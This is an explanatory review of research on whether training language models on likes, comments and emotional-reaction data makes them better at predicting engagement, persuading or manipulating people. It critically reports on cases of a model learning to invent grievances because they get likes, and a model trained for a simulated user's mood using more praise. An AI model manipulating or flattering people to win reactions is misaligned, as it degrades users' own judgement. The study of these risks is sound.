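# Does training on engagement and emotional reaction data make AI models more persuasive?

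## Engagement data, emotional reactions and persuasion

Social media platforms record how people respond to each post, including whether they like it, reply to it, share it, follow a link or linger on a video. These records are called engagement data. Some also show emotion, as when a reader presses an "angry" button instead of a thumbs-up. Engagement data accumulates without anyone paying annotators, which makes it attractive for training language models, the AI systems that learn to write from very large collections of text. Does training on engagement data make a model better at persuading people?

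There is good evidence that training on engagement and emotional reaction data helps a model predict which messages will do well, and reasonable evidence that it helps a model write messages that get more clicks and likes. There is little evidence that it helps a model change more minds. Where researchers have clearly made a model better at shifting opinions, they mostly trained it on arguments and persuasive conversations and made little use of like counts. The evidence on manipulation is even less clear, partly because people disagree about what manipulation is.

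### What platforms record

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), written by platform employees and academics, defines engagement as an action a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment or time spent watching. It distinguishes engagement from surveys, in which the platform asks people whether a post was worth their time, and from quality scores, which rate an item regardless of who sees it.

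X (2026), the platform once known as Twitter, gives a concrete list in the notes to its ranking code. For each post that might appear in a user's feed, a model estimates the probability of 15 actions. Most are friendly or neutral: liking, replying, reposting, clicking, dwelling on the post, following its author. Four are hostile, namely pressing "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. The system then computes

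score = Σ (weight × probability of the action),

with negative weights for actions such as blocking, and sorts the feed by the result. The weights themselves are mostly a secret. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, went through the code that the company released in 2025 and found 30 weights, all set to zero, with the real values stored elsewhere.

These acts differ a good deal in what they reveal. A like takes one tap, and it is often unclear what the person liked. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys, where a like could be for the ceremony, the artist or the dress. People usually click before reading anything beyond the headline, so a click measures curiosity. A reply takes more effort, but furious and grateful replies count the same, and distinguishing them requires reading the text. An emotion label names a feeling, but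 it matters whether the label came from a reader pressing a button, a paid annotator reporting how the text made them feel, or software guessing from the comments.

"Deltas" on the Reddit forum Change My View are about as close as ordinary platform data get to a record of changed minds. People on the forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and a user can award a delta to a comment that changed their view. The same comment can also collect upvotes, which *PerSo* (2026) describes as a sign of the community's approval. One limitation of deltas is that they come from a forum whose users arrive expecting an argument.

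People also engage with things they dislike. Cunningham and colleagues quote Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg as saying that users engage more, on average, with posts that come close to breaking the company's rules, even when they later say they didn't like them. When engagement is used as a reaction label in training data, the label therefore doesn't show whether people liked the message, and a model can't learn the difference from it.

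### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of persuasive AI tend to run together four claims about a model:

1. It predicts how people will react to a message.
2. It writes messages that get the reactions.
3. It changes what people believe or do.
4. It manipulates them.

Suppose a town plans to replace a row of parking spaces with a bus lane, and a resident posts, "They're stealing our high street and nobody even asked us. Share if you've had enough!" The post gets 4,000 likes. A model could have written it and predicted the likes. But nearly all the likes come from people who already hated the bus lane, and who rate their support for it at 5 out of 100 both before and after reading the post. The lane's supporters read it and stay at 80. So the post gets a strong reaction but causes almost no belief change, which is the difference in people's stated opinions before and after a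 message, or between those who saw it and a control group who did not. If the town had in fact held three public meetings about the plan, the post is also deceptive, whether or not it changed anyone's mind.

A neighbour replies underneath with shop takings from the next town before and after a similar lane opened there. Six people like the reply. Two undecided readers move from 40 to 60.

*Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025) tested whether AI models can predict and generate engaging comments, but not whether those comments persuade people. BERTimbau, a Portuguese language model, predicted the popularity of real comments with 88% accuracy from their text alone. The researchers also trained a model on the most-liked comments, and its output received an estimated engagement score of 7.25, compared with 2.20 for a model trained on randomly chosen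 comments. The paper describes such comments as persuasive, but the score was calculated from similarity between texts, with no readers involved. It is an indirect measure of likes, which are themselves an indirect measure of influence.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition. It counts a text as persuasive only to the extent that readers' positions differ before and after reading it, and excludes ratings of how convincing the text seemed. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes what is probably the largest public experiment of this kind, in which more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed politics with chatbots. Their attitudes moved by around 10 points out of 100 on average compared with a control group, a measure that can't be derived from counts of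 likes.

Some evidence also suggests that a style can sound engaging without being persuasive. *Persuasion Index* (2026) relates features of language to persuasive success in several collections of arguments. Direct address, rhetorical questions and frequent personal pronouns did not reliably indicate which argument was more persuasive. This evidence is limited, because such surface features may capture very little of how involved a reader feels, and none of them is a direct measure of engagement, such as a count of likes.

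### Where persuasion shades into manipulation

Persuasion here means changing a person's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, rather than by offering reasons they can examine, as rational persuasion does. Scholars disagree about both definitions. Some count force and threats as persuasion, while others, including Simon, use the word only for giving reasons. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, take a middle position and treat manipulation as one kind of persuasion. They call an AI output manipulative if it is likely to shape someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by misrepresenting information or exploiting mental shortcuts, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making.

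They concede that the distinction is hard to apply in practice. A fitness coach may cite solid research on the benefits of exercise and shame a client about their body in the same session.

Philosophers have tried to define manipulation more precisely, without much agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) groups most definitions into three families. The first holds that manipulation bypasses a person's reason, typically by staying hidden. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a definition of roughly this type: influence without the target's full awareness or understanding. But nagging and guilt trips are visible, and most people would call them manipulative. The second family treats manipulation as trickery that leads the target into a false belief or an inappropriate emotion, but peer pressure often involves no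 trick. The third treats it as pressure short of coercion, which covers nagging but leaves out plain deceit. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a survey of these definitions, tentatively concludes that none will capture manipulation.

Two of the disputes bear directly on models that learn from reactions. The first is about when emotional appeals are manipulative. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to lungs appeal to emotion, and few people object to them. Calling every emotional appeal manipulation would make the term far too broad, so we need a test for which ones count. A model that has learned to stir up anger or pity has not necessarily learned to manipulate, because that depends on whether the feeling fits the facts.

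The other dispute concerns intent. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) identifies incentives, intent, covertness and harm as the key concepts in definitions of manipulation, and warns that systems might learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it. Training on likes is an obvious way this could happen. The company doesn't want its model to invent grievances about bus lanes, but invented grievances get likes, so the model learns to produce them. A definition that requires intent to manipulate would exclude this case, while the one from El-Sayed and colleagues would include it because it considers how the output is likely to influence people.

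*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) treats manipulation as a harm in itself, because it undermines a person's ability to deliberate, and counts any bad outcomes as a further harm. In the paper's experiments, how often a model tried manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how successful it was at changing people's beliefs or behaviour.

### How a reaction gets into a model

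Developers build a language model in stages, and reaction labels can enter at each of them.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word, from an enormous body of text. Most of what it learns about how people talk to one another comes from this stage.

Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This makes the responses in those examples more probable, so a model fine-tuned on sonnets will tend to answer in sonnets.

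A reward model is a separate model that scores text but does not generate it. The score predicts how well people will respond to the text. Developers train the reward model on human judgements or recorded reactions.

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates text and receives a score, often from a reward model. Training then makes high-scoring text more likely. Because the language model has no example answer to copy, it can learn to produce anything that scores well, including things its developers would not have thought of or wanted.

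Given these stages, there are at least five ways in which a reaction can shape what a model learns:

- As plain text. A discussion thread in the pretraining data contains a post followed by its replies, and a model that learns to predict the replies learns something about what provokes what. Nobody has to attach a label.
- As a filter. Developers keep the popular messages and throw the rest away, as the Brazilian researchers did with top-liked comments. The model need not see a like count, and it never learns what an unpopular comment looks like.
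- As a written tag. The label goes into the text of the example. Singh, Baths and Shah (2024), in *Teaching Human Behavior Improves Content Understanding Abilities of VLMs*, fine-tuned a model on 730,000 images and videos and had it produce the likes or views and the top comments for each. A second copy, which learned from the same media without the reactions, performed about as well as the original model, while the copy that saw the reactions did better on tasks such as recognising emotions. The reactions evidently carried information, though the skill they improved was understanding content.
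- As a comparison. The model sees two messages along with the fact that one beat the other, and learns to favour the winner. Dalmiere and colleagues paired arguments for the same claim when one had shifted readers' ratings by over two points more than the other. They also describe an earlier project that made 1.57 million pairs of tweets in which the winner was simply the tweet with more likes. The training format is much the same in both cases, and the lesson could be quite different.
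- As a reward. A reward model trained on past reactions scores new drafts, and developers either keep the best draft or use the scores for reinforcement learning. X's ranking formula already does the scoring half of this job, except that it chooses among posts that already exist.

### Why raw like counts mislead

All five routes depend on people's reactions to a message reflecting the message itself, but reactions often reflect who wrote it, when it was posted or which platform it appeared on.

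*The effect of wording on message propagation* (Tan, Lee and Pang, 2014) compared tweets that the same user had posted twice, changing only the spacing. If wording alone decided how far a tweet travels, both copies should get the same number of retweets. For users with more than 5,000 followers who posted the copies within 12 hours of each other, the two counts were close, with a correlation of 0.853 (1 would be a perfect match). For all other identical pairs, the correlation was only 0.305. Later research therefore used matched pairs of messages that share an author, a time and a meaning but differ in wording.

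Twitter then showed tweets in chronological order, so the researchers didn't have to account for a ranking algorithm, but anyone who collects likes from X today does. In the 2025 code, Bekavac and Mayer found that the author's verification status, which users can buy, feeds into the model that ranks posts. The 2023 code directly multiplied paying authors' scores by four for viewers who followed them and by two for everyone else. Under the 2025 default settings, a reply from an account that the viewer doesn't follow keeps about 56% of its score, and posts older than 48 hours are removed before scoring. Posts that the system expects to do well get more viewers and therefore more likes, so a dataset of likes partly reflects the platform's earlier predictions.

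Early votes on a comment also influence later ones. Sinan Aral, one of the researchers behind a 2013 experiment, told MIT News that it is hard to tell whether a highly rated comment is good, because early approval may have attracted more approval. To test this, the team randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments on a news site. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports that artificially raising a comment's rating made further positive ratings 32% more likely and increased its final rating by 25% on average. Readers tended to correct unfair negative ratings.

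Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, gave random Reddit posts a single upvote within an hour of finding them and checked the scores four days later. The upvote raised posts' final scores by 11% on average and their chance of reaching 2,000 points by about 25%. An upvote did not reliably raise comments' final scores, but a single random downvote lowered them by 37%, with no sign of the correction seen in the earlier experiment. In both studies, a vote unrelated to the text could change the final score.

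Even without these distortions, engagement counts would overrepresent the most active users. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a small fraction of users commonly accounts for most of the engagement on a platform, so a model trained on likes learns mainly what that minority enjoys.

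## Predicting which message will get more likes

Matched pairs remove some of these distortions and let researchers test whether people or models can read two versions of a message and tell which did better.

### From matched tweets to behaviour tokens

Tan and colleagues found their pairs by looking for Twitter users who had shared the same link twice with different text. For example, the account cactus_music twice asked its followers to support food trucks. It first reminded them that a food truck had probably saved them from hunger at some point, and that tweet got 2 retweets. It later described the trucks as small, independent local businesses, and that tweet got 13.

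The researchers began with 1.77 million pairs of tweets and kept only 11,404. They first applied the 12-hour and 5,000-follower limits from their test with identical tweets. They then removed the half of the remaining pairs with the most similar wording, and finally kept only the pairs with the biggest differences in retweets. Even on these relatively clear cases, the 106 online participants picked the tweet with more retweets only 61.3% of the time on average, when guessing would get 50%. One person scored 85%, and eight scored below 50%. In an earlier test by other researchers, where the two tweets could differ in author and topic, two people had scored between 74% and 81%. Much of our apparent ability to spot a popular post may therefore come from recognising popular people and subjects.

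A fairly simple classifier, using word counts and hand-picked features such as length, was right about 66% of the time on pairs of tweets it hadn't seen before. Longer, more informative tweets tended to win, and so did tweets that asked people to share them.

DialogRPT, a set of language models released in 2020, applied the same idea to Reddit. It learned to rank replies to the same comment by the votes they received, which kept the topic and audience roughly constant.

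A team from Adobe and several universities then added people's reactions to the text that a general-purpose model learns from. In *Large Content and Behavior Models to Understand, Simulate, and Optimize Content*, Khandelwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the usual training collections contain messages but leave out what the recipients did. For example, an archive of 600,000 emails from the energy company Enron has no record of who opened them or for how long. The team added the reactions as written tags, which they called "behaviour tokens" (tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and predicts). The description of a video might end by stating that 346,000 people had viewed it and 2.3% had liked it. They fine-tuned Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), to predict both the reaction from the content and the content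 from the reaction.

The resulting model predicted whether a company's tweet would get many likes or few much better than GPT-3.5, a far larger OpenAI model. On tweets posted after the training data ended, it was right 74% of the time, against 59% for GPT-3.5 with a few examples in its prompt. On brands that were not in its training data, it scored 98% against 64%. The 98% is hard to trust because unfamiliar brands should, if anything, be harder to predict. These tweets were not in matched pairs, and the model was also given the account and posting time for each one, so the score may partly reflect differences between accounts.

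Another test shows that this kind of skill is easy to overrate. YouTube publishes a curve of how often viewers replay each part of a video, and the model had to predict points on that curve to within 5 on a scale of 100. When only a few points were hidden, it succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 38% for GPT-4. When the whole curve was hidden, it succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 14% for GPT-4 and the 10% that would be expected from random guessing. Most of its success therefore came from filling gaps in a curve it could already see.

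Khandelwal and colleagues found signs that training on one kind of reaction data helps a model predict another. A model trained on YouTube data and then on 1,000 email examples predicted click rates for new groups of customers better than one trained on 350,000 email examples alone. But on a separate test of YouTube videos, which included predicting the proportion of likes to dislikes, GPT-3.5 had a much smaller error than the specially trained model.

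### Building 1.57 million pairs

Several of the same researchers went on to combine behaviour tokens with matched pairs. Singh, Singla and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, built PersuasionBench, a benchmark (a standard set of tests) made from company tweets. They chose companies because a brand tends to sell the same things for years and to advertise them in many different ways. Their filtering went like this:

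1. They started with the tweets of about 10,000 business accounts from 2007 to January 2023. The paper gives the total as 180 million in one place and 168 million in another.
2. They removed replies, which left 79 million tweets, and then everything from before 2015, which left 46 million.
3. They removed tweets of fewer than five words (22.2 million left) and tweets with fewer than four likes (13.2 million left).
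4. They removed accounts that had posted fewer than 100 tweets in total or more than ten a day, and accounts that often linked to news. This left 8.9 million.
5. They removed accounts that didn't belong to organisations, first with a language model and then by hand. The final set had 3.9 million tweets from 2,245 accounts.

The third step also excludes messages that failed completely, so a model trained on this data learns to distinguish modestly successful messages from very successful ones.

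The researchers then paired tweets that came from the same account within 45 days of each other, had similar meanings and differed a lot in likes. They compared meanings using a model that turns each tweet into a list of numbers, with similar lists for tweets about similar things. If one tweet simply reworded the other, the similarity between their lists had to exceed 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. Some other types of pair needed only 0.6, but the two tweets also had to share much of their spelling. No tweet could appear in more than 20 pairs. This process produced about 1.57 million pairs.

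A typical pair of tweets comes from Dell's Indian account. At 11:30 on 11 December 2020, it advertised equipment for people working from home, promising "purpose-built solutions that meet their specific needs" and better productivity, and got 8 likes. At 11:30 the next morning, it advertised the same range with the line "Protect your employees working from home as if they were in the office" and got 362. In training, the model receives both tweets, along with the account and the date, and learns to predict that the second got more likes. In a different task, it receives only the first tweet and learns to write the second.

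The second tweet, which appeals to security, got 45 times as many likes as the first, which appeals to productivity, but the difference in appeal may not be the cause. As printed in the paper, the first tweet misspells the campaign's hashtag, so anyone browsing that hashtag would have missed it. Dell may also have paid to promote only the second tweet, which none of the filters above would catch. A single pair isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Over a million pairs, accidents like these should partly average out, but anything that regularly accompanies popular tweets, such as an advertising budget for big product launches, would not.

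Some pairs are less well matched than this one. In August 2018, Greenpeace New Zealand posted two tweets within 18 days, each celebrating a win for the oceans. The first, about plastic bags, got 14 likes, and the second, about seabed mining, got 356. In another pair, the tweets advertise different graphics cards. Here the model may be learning which news or product people care about, which is useful to a marketer but has little to do with wording. Tan and colleagues used a much stricter standard, requiring both tweets to share the same link and be posted at most 12 hours apart. Pictures can also differ, because in the largest group, of about 700,000 pairs, one or both tweets could include an image, which the model received as a written description.

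Singh and colleagues checked whether timing was distorting their results. The number of days between two tweets had almost no correlation with the difference in their likes (−0.006). The hour and day of the week explained 11% of the variation in an account's likes before filtering and 1.3% after. These results suggest that timing caused little distortion, but they don't rule out that something else changed between the two tweets, as it clearly did for Greenpeace.

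### How often models pick the winner

The researchers set two prediction tasks. In one, the model reads a pair of tweets and predicts which got more likes, so chance is 50%. Language models often favour the first option, so the model sees every pair in both orders, and a model that always chose the first would score exactly 50%. In the other, the model reads a single tweet and predicts whether its likes fall in a low, medium or high band compared with other tweets from that month. The researchers give chance as 33%.

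They held back three sets of tweets for testing: a random sample, tweets from brands that were not in the training data, and tweets from after the training period. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the random and unseen-brand tests.

| Model | Better of two tweets | Same, unseen brands | Three bands | Same, unseen brands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
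| Vicuna 13B, five examples | 50.1 | 50.9 | 35.8 | 34.1 |
| GPT-3.5, five examples | 51.5 | 50.1 | 36.3 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4, ten examples | 56.2 | 55.1 | 40.3 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4o, ten examples | 62.1 | 61.9 | 44.3 | 45.1 |
| Vicuna 13B after training on likes | 80.9 | 77.3 | 61.3 | 57.8 |

The two Vicuna rows show the same model before and after training on likes. Its accuracy rose from chance to four correct predictions out of five, an improvement too large to be noise. This is the study's best evidence that engagement data teaches a model to predict engagement.

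The three-band result is harder to interpret because its 33% baseline only makes sense if each band had about the same number of test tweets. The low band covers the bottom 30% of tweets, the medium band the next 50% and the high band the top 20%. If the test tweets fell into the bands in those proportions, a model that always answered "medium" would be right half the time. The choice between two tweets doesn't have this problem, so it is the safer result to rely on.

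The team also trained a version of the model on single tweets only, without the matched pairs. It learned to predict a tweet's likes and to write a tweet for a given number of likes. This version picked the tweet with more likes 77.9% of the time, only three points less than the version trained on pairs. Most of the ability therefore seems to come from ordinary like counts, at least when there are millions of them from carefully filtered accounts.

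The trained model scored three to four points lower on unseen brands in each task. So some of what it learned was specific to particular companies, but most of it also applied to new ones. Generalizing this well took a lot of data. Halfway through training, the model scored 73.3% on the random pairs and only 64.5% on unseen brands, a gap of almost nine points.

The brands are all companies advertising to their followers, and other audiences may reward different language. *Successful Rhetorics* (Mohammadinodooshan and Carlsson, 2025) analysed 5.5 million tweets from 1,553 news publishers. Highly biased and unreliable publishers got more engagement when they used language that conveyed status or risk, whereas the least biased publishers benefited more from analytical language. A model that has learned what works for one group could easily give bad advice to the other.

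Simple features don't explain the model's predictions. Singh and colleagues found that hashtags, emojis and positive or negative sentiment could not account for why one tweet in a pair got more likes than the other. To judge rewritten tweets, the researchers trained another copy of the model on all the data, including the test tweets and their likes. Even this copy picked the tweet with more likes in only 82.3% of the random pairs. One pass through the data may not have been enough for it to memorise the answers, but the likelier explanation is that a good part of a tweet's success depends on things other than its text.

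The team also looked at more than 1,000 advertisements by a large company and found almost no correlation (0.08) between the money marketers assigned to an advertisement and the clicks it got. They took this as a sign that marketers are poor at predicting what will work, but the evidence is weak because companies set advertising budgets for many reasons besides expected clicks.

GPT-4o, the newest model in the comparison, dates from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since then. Among the models in the table without special training on likes, scores rose steadily from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. A current model would probably score higher still, so the trained Vicuna's 19-point lead over GPT-4o is a poor guide to how much an engagement dataset would add today.

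### What happens when the labels are backwards

In an earlier version of the same paper, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024) tested how much a language model has already learned about popularity before training on like counts. They swapped the labels in the training data so that the less popular tweet in each pair was labeled the winner. They trained the model on about four million of these reversed examples, then tested it against the true labels.

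With correct labels, the model had reached about 80% accuracy. For a network that starts from random numbers and has had no earlier training on text, reversed labels are as easy to learn as correct ones, because the two tasks are the same except that the answers are swapped. If such a network could reach 80% when trained on the correct labels, it should also match the reversed labels 80% of the time when trained on those, and so be right 20% of the time.

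The actual score was 38%, which means the model agreed with the false labels only 62% of the time, compared with 80% for the true ones. The true pattern was easier to learn than its opposite. The likely explanation is pretraining, which presumably included a lot of advertising and discussion of what people like.

Before any training on likes, however, the model scored no better than chance, so it could not yet use that knowledge to make predictions. Pretraining may have taught it relevant associations, such as which phrases sound lively and which sound dull, without teaching it to apply them to a question about likes. If so, training on correct labels partly taught the model to use what it had already learned.

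The 20% is what the researchers would expect from an untrained network, but they did not train one to check. The 38% is also still well below 50%, so the model mostly followed the backwards labels. Still, the result makes it harder to say how much of a model's ability comes from engagement data, because the model apparently had some of the relevant knowledge already.

### Do the predictions carry over to other tasks?

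Singh and colleagues say their work is about persuasion, and they cite tests outside Twitter to justify the word. In all of these tests, the model predicts how people responded to something, and nobody reads an argument that the model wrote.

The most relevant test uses data from the AI company Anthropic, which had asked people for their view of a claim, such as that emotional AI companions should be regulated, before and after showing them an argument written by a person or an AI model. Singh and colleagues gave each model the claim, the person's starting opinion and the argument, and asked it to predict the final opinion on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". They calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put people in exactly the right order and 0 if there is no relationship.

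Vicuna scored 0.07 before training on company tweets and 0.47 afterwards, which put it ahead of two much larger models: GPT-4, with 0.23, and Llama 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, with 0.30. GPT-4o did best, with 0.51. It is surprising that training on company tweets helped at all with arguments about public policy.

But the model is given each person's starting opinion, which is a large part of the answer. Suppose seven people start at seven different points on the scale, and an argument moves the lowest six up by one. A model that ignored the argument and repeated everyone's starting opinion would get nearly every final answer wrong, yet its rank correlation would be almost perfect because the order of the people has hardly changed. The results don't include a score for this strategy. If most people in the study moved only a little, it could have beaten every model tested.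 The untrained Vicuna's 0.07 suggests that it wasn't even copying the starting opinion, so some of its improvement may come from handling this kind of question better. Testing whether a model can predict belief change would require comparing its predictions with the size of each person's shift.

In another test, more than 20,000 users of a company's app could use a tool that wrote social media captions and vote each caption up or down. Singh and colleagues asked the models to predict the votes. With five examples, the untrained Vicuna got 49%, no better than chance. The best version trained on tweets got 63%, but Llama 3 got 64% and GPT-4o got 65% without special training, and the margins of error overlap. The models also had to choose the reason a user gave for the vote, which they would get right 15% of the time by chance. The trained model scored 53% and GPT-4o scored 54%.

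For 30,000 of that best version's training examples, Vicuna itself had written an explanation of why the winning tweet might have done better. The explanations made little difference to its predictions about tweets, but they raised its score on the votes by four points, and by seven when it had no examples to work from. Perhaps writing down reasons helps the model learn something less specific to Twitter.

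The last of these tests used 2,187 posts from a company's marketing blog. The models had to classify each post's views, and the time readers spent on it, as low, medium or high, using details such as the title, author, date and tags. For views, the best trained model scored 68.8% with five examples, compared with 49.7% for the untrained Vicuna. GPT-4 scored 64.7% with five examples and 70.4% with ten. So training on likes again brought a small model to the level of a much larger one, but not beyond it.

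For reading time, the trained model scored 50.9% and GPT-4 scored 50.1%. The researchers compare these scores with a chance level of 33%, but they defined the medium group as the middle half of the posts, so answering "medium" every time would have scored about 50%.

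## Predicting and evoking feelings

A like count shows that people reacted to a message but not what they felt. Most emotion labels don't fill that gap because they describe the writer's feelings, not the audience's.

### Whose emotion a label describes

Someone who posts "Finally, the neighbours' dog is gone!" is expressing relief, but a dog owner who reads it may feel disgust. Sentiment analysis software, which identifies the feeling a text expresses, could detect the relief perfectly without being able to predict how readers will react. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) distinguishes four things that an emotion label can describe: what the writer felt, what the writer expressed, what readers think the writer felt, and what readers feel themselves. Most labelled datasets are meant to capture what the writer expressed, but a model that is supposed to provoke feelings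 needs data on what readers feel.

Two well-known older resources illustrate the problem, because both use labels that describe the writer's emotion. DeepMoji (2017) is a model that learned from more than a billion tweets to predict which emoji the writer had included, so its labels come from writers. GoEmotions (2020) is a collection of 58,000 Reddit comments that paid readers labeled with the emotions each comment expressed.

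*EmoBank* (2022) had crowd workers rate both the emotion that a text expresses and the emotion that it evokes, with separate instructions for each. For the second task, it asked how an average reader would feel, partly because this made careless workers easier to spot, so even the "evoked" labels are guesses about other people's feelings.

Writers and readers also disagree about what a text expresses. *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021) describes a model trained on the emotions that users of the social network Vent had assigned to their own posts. The model's predictions matched readers' labels better than the writers' own. The readers didn't agree much with each other either. On average, fewer than two of the five readers of a post chose its most common label.

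Describing the emotion a picture shows can require different words from describing the emotion it evokes. In *EmoGenie* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated images, annotators label the emotion on a person's face with words such as "happiness" and "surprise", but choose from a list that includes "awe", "amusement" and "contentment" to label their own reaction to an image.

### What likes and comments taught a vision model

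Reactions on social platforms come from the audience, so a model might learn from them what emotions content evokes. The best test of this is Behavior-LLaVA, a vision and language model that Singh and colleagues trained to predict the likes and top comments of 730,000 images and videos.

About 480,000 of the items came from two Reddit forums and 250,000 from YouTube. Behavior-LLaVA was also trained to describe the scenes in each item, using descriptions written by another AI model. Any improvement in its ability to recognise emotions could therefore have come from the extra pictures or the other model's descriptions rather than the reactions.

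The control model, Ad-LLaVA, started from the same base model, LLaMA-VID, and was trained on the same data without the likes and comments, so a difference between the two models suggests that training on the reactions caused it.

The table shows the percentage of images for which each model named the right emotion. "Task training" means further training on the benchmark's own labelled examples.

| Benchmark | Base | Control | With reactions | Base, after task training | Control, after task training | With reactions, after task training |
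|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPSa | 43.4 | 43.2 | 58.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 | 87.4 |
| Abstract | 43.2 | 43.0 | 64.2 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 81.4 |
| Emotion6 | 40.4 | 43.2 | 49.7 | 62.9 | 62.7 | 72.3 |
| EmoSet | 45.2 | 44.4 | 50.4 | 80.3 | 79.9 | 83.2 |

The control stayed within one point of the base model in seven of the eight comparisons, so the extra media contributed almost nothing. Behavior-LLaVA beat the base model by an average of 29% without task training and 9% with it. These gains are relative, so an improvement of five percentage points on EmoSet counts as 11%. The average also weights every benchmark equally, although Abstract, which shows the biggest gain without task training, has only 228 images and EmoSet has about 118,000.

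Most of these benchmarks seem to measure evoked emotion more than expressed emotion. IAPSa and EmoSet use the same eight emotions that EmoGenie offers for viewers' own reactions, and Abstract uses a similar set. The Abstract pictures contain only colours and textures, so the model has no faces to read.

Behavior-LLaVA also did better on video. On CAER, a set of clips from television shows, it was 51% accurate without task training, while the base model and the control were both 27% accurate. After task training, it scored 79% and the base model scored 76%. Across three video benchmarks, its average relative gain fell from 52% to 3% after task training. Ordinary emotion labels can apparently teach a model much of what Behavior-LLaVA learned from the reactions.

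GPT-4V, a much stronger OpenAI model of the time, scored between 65% and 83% on the four image benchmarks without any special training, higher on each than Behavior-LLaVA scored before task training. After task training, Behavior-LLaVA overtook GPT-4V, but the base model, given the same task training, also did so on three of the four. As with the like predictions in the previous section, reaction data mainly brought a small model closer to a larger one.

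### Comments taught more than likes

Singh and colleagues also trained versions of the model on one kind of data at a time and compared them with versions that learned which objects drew people's attention in 10,000 images. The CAER scores here come after task training and the EmoSet scores come without it.

| What the model learned to predict | CAER | EmoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra (base model) | 75.6 | 45.2 |
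| Likes and views | 76.2 | 47.1 |
| Which objects people looked at | 76.4 | 48.0 |
| Titles | 78.1 | 48.1 |
| Comments | 79.1 | 49.6 |
| Full reaction dataset | 79.3 | 50.4 |

Comments alone produced nearly all of the improvement, while likes and views did slightly worse than the much smaller attention dataset. This makes sense because a video with 40,000 likes could be funny or sad, and a comment like "I wasn't ready for that ending" helps show which.

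Training only on comments also helped the model predict likes and views. It explained 19% of the variation in them, while the base model did worse than guessing the average. Training only on likes and views, however, hardly improved on the base model's predictions of comments.

But titles produced about two-thirds as much improvement as comments, even though the person who posts a video writes its title before any audience has reacted. Some of the benefit of comments may therefore come from their being human descriptions of the content, whether or not they reveal how the audience felt. Comparing against the control model doesn't rule this out, because its descriptions were machine-written.

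These results suggest that the text of replies is more useful training data than counts of likes, though it is unclear how far this applies to text-only models. The researchers included one text test related to feelings, in which the model judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Behavior-LLaVA scored 84% and the base model 80%, but the researchers reported no score for the control, and the test covers what the reviewer expressed rather than what a reader would feel.

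### Predicting how readers will feel

More recent tests compare models directly with readers. For *LitArc-Bench* (2026), 81 adults read excerpts from a set of 39 Chinese-language literary texts and gave 9,020 ratings of their emotions. Stories tend to have similar shapes, so if tension usually builds towards the end, a model could look perceptive by predicting rising tension every time. *LitArc-Bench* therefore compares the models with a baseline that uses only readers' ratings at the same point in other excerpts.

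Three models detected emotional patterns that were specific to each text. Models also detected most of the strong shifts that went against the usual pattern. They were less reliable at predicting the actual ratings and how readers' sense of being in control would change over an excerpt. A model might correctly predict that a scene would upset people but misjudge by how much.

Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) also reached a favourable conclusion in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*. But agreement with an average rating can hide large differences between people. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026) is a benchmark for cases where people from different cultures feel differently about the same material, and a model that predicts the average well could do badly on it.

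### Rewarding a model for a better mood

All of these tests ask a model to recognise a feeling. To train a model to cause one, developers can use the feeling as the reward in reinforcement learning. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, did this with simulated people. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, played a user with a personality, a problem, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. Training went like this:

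1. The simulated user opened the conversation, and the model in training replied.
2. The simulator reasoned about how the reply would make this person feel and updated an emotion score between 0 and 100.
3. It then wrote the user's next message to fit the new mood.
4. The conversation ended after at most ten turns, or earlier if the user's mood hit bottom or they got what they wanted.
5. The reward was the final emotion score divided by 100.

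Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, was trained on 500 scenarios. On 100 new scenarios, its average emotion score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that left the user with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. In everyday chats, which weren't part of the training, its score rose less, from 37.8 to 62.1. Its mathematics score hardly changed.

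These results come from the best version, which wrote out its reasoning before each reply. As training progressed, it used more praise and tried harder to identify what the user really wanted. It rarely gave advice, but the advice it gave at first lowered the simulated user's mood and later improved it.

No humans took part in these tests. DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing, so the model may have learned what pleases DeepSeek-V3's simulation of a distressed person. The researchers call the rewards "verifiable" because each change in the score follows from reasoning that others can inspect, but nobody had checked whether real people would feel the same way.

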